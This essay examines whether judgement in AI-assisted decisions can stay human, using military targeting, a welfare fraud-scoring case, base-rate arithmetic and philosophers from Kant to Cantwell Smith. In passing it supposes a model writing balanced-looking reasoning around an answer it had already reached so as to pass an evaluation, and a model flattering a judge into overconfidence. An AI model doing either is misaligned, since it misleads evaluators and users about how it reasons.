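# Human judgement and interpretive authority in AI-assisted decisions

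## The claim and the terms it depends on

In an AI-assisted decision, a computer system gives a person or an office a score, label, summary or recommendation, and an action affecting somebody follows. Welfare agencies use such systems to select claims for checking, hospitals use them to read scans, judges see risk scores before deciding on pre-trial detention, and armed forces use them to sort possible targets. The systems produce results, here called machine outputs, much faster than people can examine them. Organisations that use them usually respond to the worry this raises by promising, in some form, that the machine does the analysis and judgement stays human.

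Judgement here means deciding what a particular case calls for when no rule settles it, and standing by the reasons. Calculation means deriving a result from given inputs by a procedure, however complex. Philosophers and computer scientists have long argued over whether the two differ in kind, but people who make the promise mostly assume they do.

### How people make the claim

Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command and ran the American campaign against Iran in 2026, gave the military version of the claim in a video on 11 March 2026. He said that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot" and that AI tools do in seconds work that used to take hours or days (DefenseScoop, *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*, 2026). At a Pentagon briefing on 16 April, he shortened this to "Humans are always in the loop" (New Kerala, *US highlights AI use in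 Iran operations*, 2026).

Other officers have put it less firmly. AP's *As the Pentagon pushes for battlefield AI, some military leaders urge caution* (2026) reports two remarks from a special forces conference in Tampa. Melissa Johnson, the top acquisition official at US Special Operations Command, said that AI should enhance operators' judgement and not replace it. Her commander, Admiral Frank Bradley, said he could see a future in which AI determines what targets to hit, so long as people have confidence that it will deliver violence only where they intend. Requiring confidence in a system is much weaker than requiring a person to make the final decision on each target, and a listener could easily miss the difference.

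Nowak (2026) gives a humanitarian version of the claim in *AllotNet*, which describes a small statistical model for deciding which households get aid first when there is not enough for everyone. Nowak's rule is that the machine executes and the human judges. The system may build a queue for human review, but it may not reject anyone on its own. A person sets the weights behind the ranking, can veto, and can ask why a household ranks where it does. Nowak's reason for caution is the record of earlier systems. A programme in Togo that ranked households from mobile-phone data missed 53 per cent of the eligible ones, though the geographic methods available to the government would have missed 55 to 67 per cent. Nowak has so far trained AllotNet only on an invented population, so the rule is a design commitment that nobody has yet observed in the field.

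In *The Role of Humans in an AI-Powered World*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025) argues that the role of humans depends on the type of question. "Is this tumor cancerous?" is a question of fact, and he writes that anyone would take the more accurate tool. Choosing the right immigration policy depends on conflicting values and has no single right answer. Schneier expects factual tasks to follow the path of chess, where a good player with a good computer could for a while beat either alone, but now the best computer wins without human help. He sees the lasting human role in conflicts of value, where machines might carry out the rules people agree on and send the hard cases back to them.

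Keith Douglas, a reader commenting under Schneier's essay, asked what the line is based on. If it means that people are better at such questions, what should happen when someone claims that a system is better at some ethical or political matter? Schneier does not settle this in his essay, and the answer depends on which of several claims he is making.

### Four claims in one slogan

"Judgement stays human" can mean at least four things:

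- Machines cannot judge (capability).
- Machines may not have the last word, whatever they can do (authority).
- A person must answer for the result (responsibility).
- Fast machines leave people enough room to judge properly (feasibility).

Different evidence bears on each claim. A better machine could refute the capability claim, unless the claim's defenders hold that nothing a machine does could ever count as judging. The authority claim is a norm, so test scores cannot refute it, though they may weaken the reasons people give for it. The responsibility claim is also a norm, but it depends partly on facts, because blaming someone is fair only if they knew enough and had enough control. The feasibility claim depends on people's workloads and how much time they have.

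Cooper asserts that humans have authority over targeting decisions but does not address whether they can feasibly exercise it. By 11 March his forces had hit more than 5,500 targets in twelve days, or roughly 460 a day. Many teams may have worked in parallel, so this rate does not show how long anyone spent on a given target. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) reports that an Army corps using the targeting software Maven did with 20 people what had taken 2,000 in 2003. At a hearing in Washington on 16 September 2026, critics warned that AI targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026). They could be right even if Cooper keeps his promise of human authority.

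Lawyers have likewise found that the phrase "human in the loop" covers several roles. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, separate corrective roles, such as catching errors and bias, from roles that concern resilience, justification, dignity and accountability. If a system came to err less often than the person checking it, there would be much less reason to have that person make corrections, but their role in accountability would be just as important.

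The classic statement of the authority claim is Joseph Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* (1976). In the 1960s Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, had written ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's sentences back into questions. He was startled by how much feeling people invested in it. He argues that some decisions should not be given to computers even if computers could make them. In a passage quoted in Berry's *The Limits of Computation* (2023), he wrote that computers can reach judicial and psychiatric decisions but "ought not be given such tasks", because even correct answers would rest "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

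The book also gives a different kind of reason on the same page: since nobody now has a way to make computers wise, nobody ought now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. Angus (1979) reproduces this reason in *Wisdom and Machines*, a review of the book. The word "now" makes the reason depend on what computers can currently do. Someone who relies on it alone would therefore have to reconsider if a wise computer were built, whereas someone who rejects the bases of the decision would not.

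### A benefit claim marked as suspect

An invented case shows how much the four claims can differ. A welfare office runs a program that scores housing-benefit claims for likely fraud. The program gives one woman's claim 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 and marks it suspect, because her payments go into a bank account that another claimant also uses. The account belongs to the woman's sister, who began accepting the payments after a bank closed the woman's own account. A caseworker must decide whether to stop the payments while the office investigates.

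Even if the program cannot judge, a person need not have the last word on everything it produces. It has matched two account numbers and cannot find out why they match, but if the flag only triggers a letter asking for a bank statement, the office can reasonably let the program send the letter. If a later system telephoned the woman, heard about the sister, and weighed the story as well as the best caseworker in the building, a legislature could still consistently insist that only an official may cut off someone's rent money.

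Authority over a decision can also be separate from responsibility for it. The office may let the program stop payments without review, and the head of the office may still have to explain a mistake to a court and pay the arrears. Or the caseworker may make the final decision but see only the label "suspect", with no reasons. Blaming her for stopping the money then seems unfair, but the supplier can point out that an official decided, and her manager can reply that the score had looked sound. If none of these people is fairly to blame, the case is a responsibility gap, which is a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible because a machine's behaviour comes between people's actions and the outcome. A closer look will often find someone who is responsible, perhaps the manager who approved a screen that showed no reasons, but making the final decision does not by itself make the caseworker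 responsible.

As for feasibility, if 300 flags arrive in an eight-hour day, the caseworker has 96 seconds for each, which is hardly enough to phone anyone. She still makes the final decision and may still be held accountable for the result. With six flags a day she has 80 minutes for each, but the extra time doesn't help her if the office's rules require her to stop payment on every score above 0.6.

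### Prediction, decision and the loop

A prediction is an estimate of something unknown, in this case how likely the claim is to be fraudulent. A decision is a choice of what to do. Getting from one to the other takes a view of how bad each kind of mistake would be. Treat the score as a probability *p*, and let *F* stand for the harm of paying a fraudulent claim and *W* for the harm of stopping an honest one. Stopping the payment then has the lower expected harm when

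*p* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *W*, which is the same as *p* > *W* / (*W* + *F*).

An office that counts the two mistakes as equally bad will stop payment above 0.5, so the woman with the score of 0.7 loses her money. An office that counts a wrongful stop as four times as bad will stop payment only above 0.8, so it will keep paying her. Both offices use the same prediction, and making it more accurate would not determine what *W* and *F* ought to be.

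This also explains why Schneier's line looks clearer in some places than in others. As *p* gets close to 0 or 1, the weights make less difference, and a very accurate reading can seem to settle the matter. But even when the prediction that a tumour is cancerous is certain, whether to operate on a frail patient who dreads surgery is still a decision. Another of Schneier's readers made the same point about self-driving cars, arguing that proof they kill fewer people overall would not oblige a society to accept the deaths they do cause.

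A system gives advice when a person still has to choose, and it makes an automated decision when its output takes effect without anyone choosing. Nowak intends the aid queue as advice, but a ranking can become more like a decision if the money runs out partway down. A household near the bottom could then go without help even though no person or machine rejected it. Nowak cites the United Nations' humanitarian overview for 2026, which counts 239 million people in need and targets 135 million of them.

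A person is in the loop when the system cannot act until that person approves. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* describes this as inserting a human between the machine and the outcome. A person is on the loop when the system acts by itself while the person watches and may intervene. If the person does nothing, through fatigue or lack of time, a system with a person in the loop does not act, but the output of a system with a person on the loop still takes effect.

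Neither phrase guarantees that anyone looked at the case. Review means that a person, the reviewer, examines the output before or after it takes effect. Staff at online platforms often review a removed post only after the user complains. Verfassungsblog (2025) discusses this arrangement and asks whether a person's mere presence brings accountability or is largely symbolic. Sign-off is formal approval, whether or not the person examined anything. The law firm DLA Piper warns that a person may be "in the loop" according to a governance document but have limited time in the actual workflow.

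The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) makes the same point more generally in a checklist for organisations, saying that how well oversight works depends heavily on how they design it and carry it out. Its definition of human oversight starts from "active involvement of at least one human operator". Signing an unread file would seem to fall short of that, whatever the separate legal tests require.

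### Interpretive authority

Interpretive authority is the recognised power to settle what an output means and what follows from it in a particular case. It is easy to confuse with the power to carry out the decision, because in a small office one person often has both.

Suppose the welfare office's manual tells caseworkers to read any score above 0.6 as probable fraud and to stop the payment. The caseworker is in the loop in the strictest sense, because nothing happens until she clicks "stop". But the people who wrote the manual have already decided what a score of 0.7 means and what follows from it. An appeal tribunal has interpretive authority but is not in the loop. Its members may never have seen the software, but they can rule that a shared bank account is not, on its own, evidence of fraud, and the office then has to restore the woman's money.

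Under this definition, interpretive authority must be recognised by others. If the caseworker feels sure that the flag is wrong but her manager and colleagues are free to ignore her, she has only an opinion. She has interpretive authority when she can record the arrangement with the sister, keep the payments going, and expect others to treat the matter as closed unless they find grounds to reopen it. The developer who chose the label "suspect" over "two claims share an account" also influenced how people read the flag, possibly a great deal, but nobody gave the developer the power to settle the woman's case.

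Separating the two powers shows that the authority claim is ambiguous. Cooper promises that a person will decide whether and when to shoot, but leaves open who determines that a building on the list is a military site. People reviewed the target at several stages before US forces struck a school in Minab on 28 February 2026, apparently all relying on the same outdated classification, according to officials whose accounts The New Indian Express (2026) relays from Bloomberg. Nowak's scheme reserves more for the person, who sets the weights and holds the veto. Someone working through a long queue might still not adjust the weights or use the veto, and Nowak does not treat human oversight as a guarantee.

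## Whether judgement differs in kind from calculation

Unless judging is a different kind of activity from calculating, better machines could disprove the claim that machines cannot judge. Thomas Hobbes denied this difference in *Leviathan* (1651), where he described reason as nothing but reckoning, meaning adding and subtracting. The best-known argument for a difference starts from what people do when they apply a rule.

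### Kant's regress

Immanuel Kant gave this argument in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781). In a definition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant’s Aesthetics and Teleology* quotes, he called judgement the capacity "to distinguish whether something falls under a given rule". His reasoning has four steps:

- To apply a rule, a person must tell whether the case in hand falls under it.
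- If telling this always took a further rule, applying the further rule would take yet another, without end.
- People do apply rules, and they finish doing so.
- At some point, therefore, a person applies a rule without consulting another one.

Kant called judgement "a peculiar talent which can be practised only, and cannot be taught". However many rules a teacher gives a pupil, the pupil may still apply them to the wrong cases.

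The caseworker reviewing the shared bank account faces the same difficulty. Suppose her manual tells her to stop payments when there is evidence of fraud, and a later page says a shared account is evidence unless the claimant has an innocent explanation. The office could add a list of innocent explanations, but however long the list, somebody would still have to decide whether the claimant's story about her sister matched an item on it.

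The argument shows that anyone who works with rules must at some point rely on something other than a rule, but it does not show that only people have something else to rely on. A computer's processor also ends the series, because its circuits carry out an instruction without looking up how to do so. A follower of Kant can reply that the processor only matches symbols, and that a person had already decided what kind of case it was when she typed "shared account" into a form. This is a good reply for programs that follow hand-written rules, because the judging took place before the program ran.

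Kant's regress argument works less well against learned systems. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable numbers, which its developers tune by running it on examples. Nobody writes a rule that tells the network what a cat looks like. The network does follow a procedure for multiplying and adding, but the regress concerns rules for applying concepts, such as "cat". Kant himself thought that people sharpen their judgement on examples. A follower of Kant could still say that the network sorts pictures without grasping what it would mean to sort them correctly. That may be true, but it doesn't follow from the regress.

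Ludwig Wittgenstein's discussion of rules in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) applies to calculation as well as judgement, although it can look like support for Kant. He imagined a pupil who has learned to add two but, after reaching 1000, writes 1004 and 1008 and insists that he is going on in the same way. The examples he has seen fit many rules, and he can misread any explanation of "the same way" as well. Wittgenstein concluded that there must be a way of grasping a rule that does not consist in interpreting it, and that people show this grasp in what they do and what they correct within a shared practice. His example is arithmetic, so if a practice makes one continuation right and another wrong, calculation depends on it as much as judgement does, and the argument does not separate the two. It does cast doubt on whether a machine follows rules or only behaves in ways that its users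 count as following them.

In the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), Kant also distinguished determining judgement from reflecting judgement. Determining judgement is placing a given particular under a universal (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), while reflecting judgement is finding a concept for particulars that are already given (PhilPapers). The caseworker uses determining judgement when she decides that a sister counts as a relative under the manual. She uses reflecting judgement when she notices several claimants whose banks have closed their accounts and recognises them as a group that the manual doesn't describe.

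Software can group cases that nobody has labelled, and a language model (a neural network that produces text) can suggest a name for the group. Whether this counts as reflection in Kant's sense depends on what reflection is for. Dunn (2021), in *Subsuming 'determining' under 'reflecting'*, describes a mainstream reading of Kant on which reflection mainly serves to produce concepts. On that reading, a machine that produces a useful new concept has done much of what reflection is for. Dunn rejects the reading because it neglects the independence of the power of judgement. If Dunn is right, producing a useful concept would not by itself show that the machine had reflected.

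### Practical wisdom and skill

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle observed that young people can be good at geometry but lack practical wisdom (*phronesis*), because it deals with particular situations, and understanding these takes experience. General statements about how to act hold only for the most part, so a wise person has to see what the situation calls for. He also thought that what people see depends on their character. He distinguished practical wisdom from cleverness, which is skill in finding the means to whatever end a person has.

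The need for experience does not count against a learned system, which may have processed more cases than any official will meet in a career. The point about character is harder to answer. A system that finds efficient means to any goal its developers set would be clever in Aristotle's sense, and greater efficiency would only make it cleverer. Someone could object that a system with good goals and a sound grasp of particular cases would reach the same verdicts as a wise person. But Aristotle held that acting justly requires both doing what a just person would do and choosing it for its own sake, from a settled character. Still, the woman who needs her rent money gets it either way, so his argument gives much more reason to think that wise people and clever machines differ in kind than that their verdicts must differ.

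From the 1960s onwards, the American philosopher Hubert Dreyfus centred his criticism of AI on skill. In *Mind over Machine* (1986), he and his brother Stuart described how learners stop relying on rules as they become experts. A novice driver changes gear at the speed the instructor named, while an experienced driver sees that the situation calls for a gear change and makes it without working anything out. Dreyfus took this account of skilled coping from Martin Heidegger, who thought that people mostly deal with things before they theorise about them. If experts do not apply rules and computers can only apply rules, computers will not become experts.

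This was a strong argument against the AI of the 1970s and 1980s, when engineers wrote down specialists' rules of thumb and had programs apply them. With neural networks, a computer no longer has to work from written rules about its subject. Computers now play chess, one of the Dreyfus brothers' own examples of skill, better than people do. But the board and rules of chess fix in advance what could be relevant to a move, and nothing similar limits what could be relevant to a welfare claim.

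In the 1992 edition of his main book on the limits of computers, Dreyfus argued that a neural network would generalise from examples as people do only if it shared their needs, desires and kind of body, because these determine which similarities matter. Language models count against the strongest version of this claim, because they have no bodies but have learned from text alone much of what people find relevant. A better test of what remains of his view is how they cope with situations that people have seldom written about.

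### Cantwell Smith on caring about the world

The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith accepts that learned systems have overcome much of what defeated rule-based programs. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he argues that those programs failed because they wrongly assumed that the world consists of distinct objects with definite properties. For example, there may be no definite answer to whether an outcrop of rock counts as an island, and therefore to how many islands are in a group. Neural networks do better because they start from fine detail rather than from predefined objects.

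Brian Cantwell Smith denies that AI systems judge. He calls what they do "reckoning", a powerful handling of representations without understanding what they are about. In the lecture abstract *Reckoning and Judgment*, he reserves judgement for deliberative thought "grounded in ethical commitment and responsible action" and suited to its situation. In a passage that Drossbucket quotes in *Let’s try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022), he calls judgement "something like phronesis", which brings him close to Aristotle. The blog enowning (2020) quotes a review by Maya Krishnan that places him in Dreyfus's tradition.

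Smith starts from the idea that whether a judgement is right depends on the thing it is about. To judge, a system must therefore be able to distinguish a thing from its own description of that thing, and must correct the description when the two disagree. It will do this reliably only if it cares whether the description is right. Since computers have no such commitment to the world, Smith concludes that they reckon rather than judge.

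Smith illustrates the point with a computer told to copy a file to the USB stick in a slot. Just before it does so, a trickster swaps the stick for another. The computer does not detect the swap and copies the file to the wrong stick. He objects that it cannot even distinguish "whatever is in the slot" from the particular stick that was there a moment ago.

An engineer could have the computer check the stick's serial number. Smith could answer that this only replaces one description with another, since a trickster might forge the number. But a person would also mistake a perfect copy for the original. The difference is that, on learning of the trick, she would accept that she had the wrong stick and look for the right one. A fairer test is therefore how a system responds to evidence that its description was wrong.

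*The Human and the Mechanical* (2024) applies Smith's conditions to ChatGPT and finds that it can extract patterns and keep its statements consistent, but lacks the connection to the world that a notion of truth requires. By 2026 developers had given many language models more of that connection. An AI agent, a system that plans steps and uses tools, can run software, read the resulting error and change its plan. In a narrow sense, it defers to the world when its plan fails. Smith could reasonably reply that an agent can do this without caring about the truth.

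Nobody has said precisely what caring would consist in. Drossbucket finds it hard to tell whether Smith is sketching a specific mechanism or leaving a placeholder for a future theory. David Chapman, commenting under the review without having read the book, guesses that Smith's key observation is that we lack a clear understanding of what caring about the world could mean. Without that understanding, no experiment could show Smith that a machine had started to judge. He limits his conclusion to AI "as currently conceived", and Philosophy Now's *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence by Brian Cantwell Smith* reports that he does not attribute the barrier to a lack of computing power. A larger model of the same design would therefore not refute him, though he leaves open the possibility that a system of a different design could judge.

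*Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts the claim more bluntly. In its account, people's judgements express what they care about and have consequences for their lives, whereas a model's judgement is a prediction of likely words, which the model can defend only by producing more plausible text. This describes the basic mechanism fairly, although developers now also tune models on people's ratings and on problems with checkable answers, so "likely" no longer means only likely to occur in written sources. People also defend their judgements by producing more sentences. The value of a defence depends on whether it relates to the grounds of the decision, and knowing that a system predicts words is not enough to establish whether it does.

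A personal stake in the outcome cannot be what qualifies someone to judge, since courts disqualify judges who have one. Smith means caring about getting the decision right, which plainly helps, because a caseworker who cares will phone the sister. But a system could also make the call whenever the evidence was thin, and if it did so as often as a careful official, its verdicts might be as good even though it didn't care. Caring has an advantage where nobody foresaw what needed checking, because a person who wants the truth will look in places that no procedure mentions. We would have to compare people and systems on such cases to find out how large that advantage is. Having something to lose seems more clearly necessary for being answerable, since an agent that can lose nothing can hardly make amends.

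*Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Judgment* (2023) objects that Smith's idea of judgement is highly idealised and leaves unclear when organisations should use AI. People often fall short of this ideal. A tired official approving her two-hundredth file of the day has the capacity to judge but is not using it. Anyone choosing between her and a machine needs to know how often and how badly each goes wrong, as well as which of them is capable of commitment.

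### Weizenbaum and alien intelligence

Weizenbaum also argued against computer judges in *Computer Power and Human Reason* on the ground that any intelligence is shaped by the problems its owner has had to face. Human beings are born helpless, depend on others, have bodies that feel pain and know that they will die. A computer might learn a great deal, and might even undergo something like socialisation, but its intelligence would remain alien to human concerns because it would not have lived that life. He therefore thought that even its correct rulings would rest on grounds no person should accept.

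Weizenbaum's argument needs a further premise, because people routinely rely on instruments, such as thermometers, that have no human experience. He has to hold that in some decisions, such as a court's or a psychiatrist's, people are owed understanding from someone who shares the human condition. That premise is plausible for a psychiatrist but less so for a clerk who checks bank statements. It is also a moral premise, so the argument does little to show that machines cannot judge.

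Language models learn from an enormous record of human lives and can describe grief or hunger in terms that people recognise. In that respect they are less alien than the programs Weizenbaum knew, but they have never been bereaved or hungry. Better descriptions will not persuade someone who thinks that lacking these experiences disqualifies a model from judgement.

### The failures of current models

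Some claims that AI models lack the capacity for judgement rest on tests rather than principles. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) collects findings that models can fail to recognise when a situation violates human values, that their stated preferences can shift when somebody rewords the prompt, and that they may treat different cases inconsistently. The paper takes these findings as evidence against crediting current models with robust moral competence, even when individual answers look right.

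That conclusion is sound only for current models, because each failing comes in degrees and a later model could have less of it. People also change their answers when a question is reworded, and a reader of Schneier's essay, writing as "A Nonny Bunny", complained that people's moral answers often depend on whether it is before or after lunch. Officials would need to take the same tests before anyone could say that models are worse.

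Good performance by a model would not settle whether judgement differs in kind from calculation. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) gives instructions for spotting what it calls early commitment in a model's written reasoning about a personal conflict. The evaluator sets aside the opening summary, divides the remaining analysis into thirds, and checks whether a verdict appears in the first third, before the model has properly considered the other side. This is a sensible test for a fault that people also criticise in human judges. But a model could pass by writing a balanced analysis around an answer it had already reached, because the test covers only the written reasoning.

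### Cox on not knowing what one ought to do

Courtney Cox, a law professor at Fordham University, argues in *Hardwiring Hercules?* (2026) that human judges have the same gap between written reasons and real ones. Cox asks what follows if neither judges nor engineers know what Hercules, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's imaginary ideal judge, would do.

Normative uncertainty is uncertainty about what one ought to do, and it can remain after all the facts are in. A self-driving car might predict exactly what would happen if it hit one person or five, and its owner could still be unsure which it should do. Cox distinguishes this uncertainty from disagreement because someone deciding alone can have it. It also differs from value alignment, the technical problem of getting a machine to do what people intend, because a person with normative uncertainty does not know what to want. Cox illustrates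 misalignment with a children's television show in which children tell a robot to make sure they never have to clean their playroom again, and it puts them in the trash. The children knew what they wanted but gave a bad instruction.

Under what computer scientists call the standard model, developers give a machine a fixed objective or set of rules to act on. To build an automated judge this way, they would have to choose a "jurisprudence", Cox's term for a complete theory of what a judge ought to do, all things considered. Cox argues, for two reasons, that it is irrational to follow the natural advice and just pick the most plausible theory.

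The first reason not to follow only the favoured theory is that doing so can create a needless risk. Suppose the developers are 51 per cent confident in a theory under which either ruling is acceptable, and 49 per cent confident in one under which ruling for the defendant is wrong. A machine that follows only the first theory may rule for the defendant, even though ruling for the plaintiff would have been acceptable under both.

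The second is that it ignores the stakes. Suppose the developers are 90 per cent confident in a theory on which ruling for the plaintiff is a minor mistake, and 10 per cent confident in another on which ruling for the defendant is a huge one. Let *m* be the cost of the minor mistake and *H* the cost of the huge one. Ruling for the plaintiff has the lower expected cost when

0.1 × *H* > 0.9 × *m*, which is the same as *H* > 9*m*.

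A machine that follows only the favoured theory will rule for the defendant however large *H* is.

This is the same arithmetic as the welfare office's threshold for stopping a payment, with the probabilities attached to theories instead of facts, and a machine could do it. So Cox's objection counts against machines that apply one theory to every case, but it does not show that judgement is beyond calculation. Cox warns, however, that such arithmetic works only if mistakes under both theories can be measured on a common scale. Some theories have no scale at all, and Cox says that nobody has a general solution. A human judge has to decide such cases anyway, but that does not show that she has a method the machine lacks.

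Cox concludes that people should ask how much to settle at once, which the article calls the scope of choice. Drivers do well to decide in advance not to swerve for squirrels, because they will have no time to think about it on the road. Courts have reason to go case by case, since a new case may reveal a feature that makes a different theory look more plausible. A standard machine settles many cases at once, while a person can stop and reconsider. This difference is real, but it is one of timing and flexibility, and newer designs may narrow it. In what computer scientists call assistance games, the machine starts out unsure of a person's objective, acts cautiously and asks questions.

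Cox's invented case of Judge Hugh Mann shows how a judge's written reasons can differ from his real ones. A woman takes control of a runaway driverless car and steers it into a cyclist to save a crowd, and the cyclist sues her. The judge gives equal credence to two theories. The answer is obvious under each theory, but the two answers are opposite, and a mistake would be equally serious under both. He can rationally decide by tossing a coin, but he cannot rationally say so in his opinion, because a ruling based on a coin toss would be wrong under both theories. He therefore publishes the reasons that belong to whichever theory the coin picked. Coin tosses are a rare and extreme case, but Cox argues that the same mismatch often arises when a judge has more confidence in one theory than another and uses a more refined method to decide.

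Cox uses the example of Judge Mann to argue against people who prefer human judges on the ground that machines cannot give their real reasons. The example is also a problem for any definition of judgement that includes standing by one's reasons, because Judge Mann cannot offer his opinion as a true history of how he decided. He can stand by it in another sense, by applying the same reasons to the next case and letting a higher court test them. The example does not rule out a machine being consistent in the same way, but somebody would have to hold it to what it had written.

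Cox also sees a use for machines in moral reasoning. Judge Deahl of the District of Columbia Court of Appeals has used ChatGPT to test his intuitions about what is common knowledge. Cox suggests that language models could also point out flaws in a judge's reasoning or principles that will later conflict. They might also give a fuller account of her scattered views than she could. The judge would still make the choice. Cox worries that a model's flattery could make her overconfident, that her skills could fade, and that the exercise might waste time. Cox offers this as a proposal and reports no experiment showing that judges reason better with such help.

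### Whether there is an answer to find

Cox writes that judges can be uncertain about what they ought to do as long as critics of a ruling do more than shout "yay" or "boo". Metaethicists, who study what moral claims are and what could make them true, disagree about how much more those critics do.

Moral realists hold that moral questions have answers that do not depend on who is judging. If so, a machine could in principle track those answers, much as a thermometer tracks temperature without caring about it. It would be hard to check whether the machine was right, because engineers can compare a thermometer with other instruments but have only people's verdicts on hard moral questions. A system that learns from those verdicts will also learn the mistakes in them, as people do when they learn from one another. A realist could still agree with Aristotle that only a person of good character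 can see the answers. Judgement would then differ in kind from calculation, but that conclusion would depend entirely on the claim about character.

Other philosophers think that the answers depend on the attitudes of the people concerned. Schneier takes this view of immigration policy, which he calls a matter of feelings, values and what a society holds dear. A Nonny Bunny replied that once somebody decides how to combine a society's values, there probably is an optimal answer, and AI might find it more easily than people do. But deciding how to combine them is most of the problem. Before any calculation starts, someone has to choose whether strong feelings count for more than weak ones, and whether the people hoping to immigrate count at all. Different choices will produce different optimal answers.

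On this view, anyone who receives a moral verdict from a machine should ask whose attitudes it expresses. They might belong to the people who wrote the training text, the workers who rated the model's answers, the company that set its rules, or the user who worded the prompt. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* notes that a model can answer from several incompatible moral perspectives and has no stable standpoint of its own. Philosophers known as expressivists go further and hold that making a moral judgement is simply expressing an attitude. If they are right, and if *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* is right that models have no values of their own, a model's moral sentences are not judgements until a person adopts them. To make judgements itself, a model would have to acquire attitudes, not just give better answers, and whether a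 machine can do so is disputed.

In public administration, many questions have answers because an institution has decided them. Whether a shared bank account is evidence of fraud depends on the statute and on what tribunals have ruled, whatever the truth about morality. A machine can follow those rulings as a clerk can, but when they leave a case open, the answer depends partly on a decision that someone with the authority to make it has not yet made.

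## How a machine output acquires a meaning

Officials and developers decide much of what the word "suspect" beside a benefit claim means before a caseworker sees it. They choose what the program should predict, which records it should learn from, how high a score should trigger a flag and what to call the flag. The caseworker then has to decide what the flag shows about a particular claimant, such as a woman whose payments go into her sister's account.

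### From data to decision

The office wants to find fraud, which usually means that a claimant deceived it on purpose. No database records what claimants intended, so the developers need a target they can observe. They could have the program predict overpayments, but many of those come from honest mistakes, including the office's own. They could also have it predict which claims investigators would call fraudulent, but then it would predict what investigators do rather than what claimants intended.

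Suppose they choose the investigators' findings. Those findings are a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the office cares about. If investigators spent years checking shared bank accounts and rarely checked anything else, most of the recorded fraud will involve shared accounts, even if other claimants cheat just as often. The program will learn to treat a shared account as a warning sign. It will then send investigators more of these claims, and what the investigators find will go into the next round of training data.

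In principle, the office sets the threshold by weighing the harm of wrongly flagging a claim against the harm of missing one it should have flagged, but it may instead set the threshold so that the program flags 670 files because it has enough investigators for 670. "Suspect" then means something like "among the claims we have the staff to check", and hiring another investigator could make more claimants suspect even if their claims haven't changed.

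The label replaces all of this with a word or two, and the wording can affect how the caseworker interprets the flag. An AI agent can make several of these choices itself while working on a case, which makes them harder to find afterwards.

### Why a high-risk claim can be probably honest

Suppose the program flags 90 per cent of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest ones, and that 2 per cent of all claims are fraudulent. Out of 10,000 claims, the office would get these numbers:

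| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Honest | 490 | 9,310 | 9,800 |
| Total | 670 | 9,330 | 10,000 |

The chance that a flagged claim is fraudulent is therefore

(0.90 × 0.02) / (0.90 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.98) = 180 / 670, or about 27 per cent.

A program that "catches 90 per cent of fraud" flags 90 per cent of fraudulent claims. Someone who hears this figure may mistake it for the probability that a flagged claim is fraudulent, which is what the caseworker needs to know. That probability is low because honest claims outnumber fraudulent ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small fraction of honest claims produces many false alarms.

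A flagged claim can fairly be called "high risk", because it is about 13 times as likely to be fraudulent as the average claim, or "probably honest", because 73 per cent of flagged claims are honest. "High risk" is more useful to a manager deciding which files to open first, who needs to compare claims with one another. An official deciding whether to stop someone's rent money needs to know the absolute probability of fraud, which is 27 per cent. Even an office that thinks stopping an honest claimant's money is no worse than paying a fraudulent claim would keep paying, because it would stop payment only if the probability of fraud were above 50 per cent.

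These figures also show that a score of 0.7 need not mean a 70 per cent chance of fraud. Suppose the office flags every score above 0.6. If the scores matched the real frequencies, more than 60 per cent of flagged claims would be fraudulent, but here only 27 per cent are. The program may still rank claims usefully, but anyone who treats its scores as probabilities will stop far too many payments.

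The meaning of a flag also depends on where the office uses the program. In a district where 10 per cent of claims were fraudulent, the same error rates would produce 900 correct flags and 450 wrong ones per 10,000 claims. A flagged claim there would probably be fraudulent, although the caseworker's screen would look the same. The office may not know its true fraud rate, or how much fraud the program misses, unless it also investigates a random sample of unflagged claims.

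Even if the figure of 27 per cent is correct, it is an average over 670 claims, some from people who share an account with a stranger in another city and others from people who share one with a sister. Once the caseworker has phoned the sister and seen the bank's letter closing the woman's account, the better comparison is with flagged claimants who have a documented family arrangement. Fraud may be very rare in that group, but perhaps nobody has counted. The caseworker has to decide which facts about the woman matter, and she cannot work that out from the program's overall error rates.

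### Understanding a rule and applying it

Investigators can at least count how often a flag is wrong. When the output is text, such as a summary of the benefit rules or a reading of a contract, people may disagree about what counts as an error.

The German philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer argued in *Truth and Method* (1960) that understanding a text, explaining it and applying it are parts of one activity. Earlier theorists had treated them as separate skills. His model was the judge, who reads a statute to find out what it requires in the case before her. Similarly, he argued that someone who refuses an order has understood it, because that person has worked out what obeying would involve in their situation. Gadamer also held that readers could not understand anything without the expectations they bring from their own time and tradition.

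In *Validity in Interpretation* (1967), the American critic E. D. Hirsch distinguished a text's meaning, which is what its author meant and stays fixed, from its significance for later readers, which changes. If Hirsch is right, a language model could summarise what a rule means and leave an official to work out its significance for a particular claimant. But whoever summarises a rule must decide what to leave out, and that takes some idea of the cases it will apply to. A summary that omits an exception for relatives will serve most claimants well but mislead a caseworker about a claimant the exception covers.

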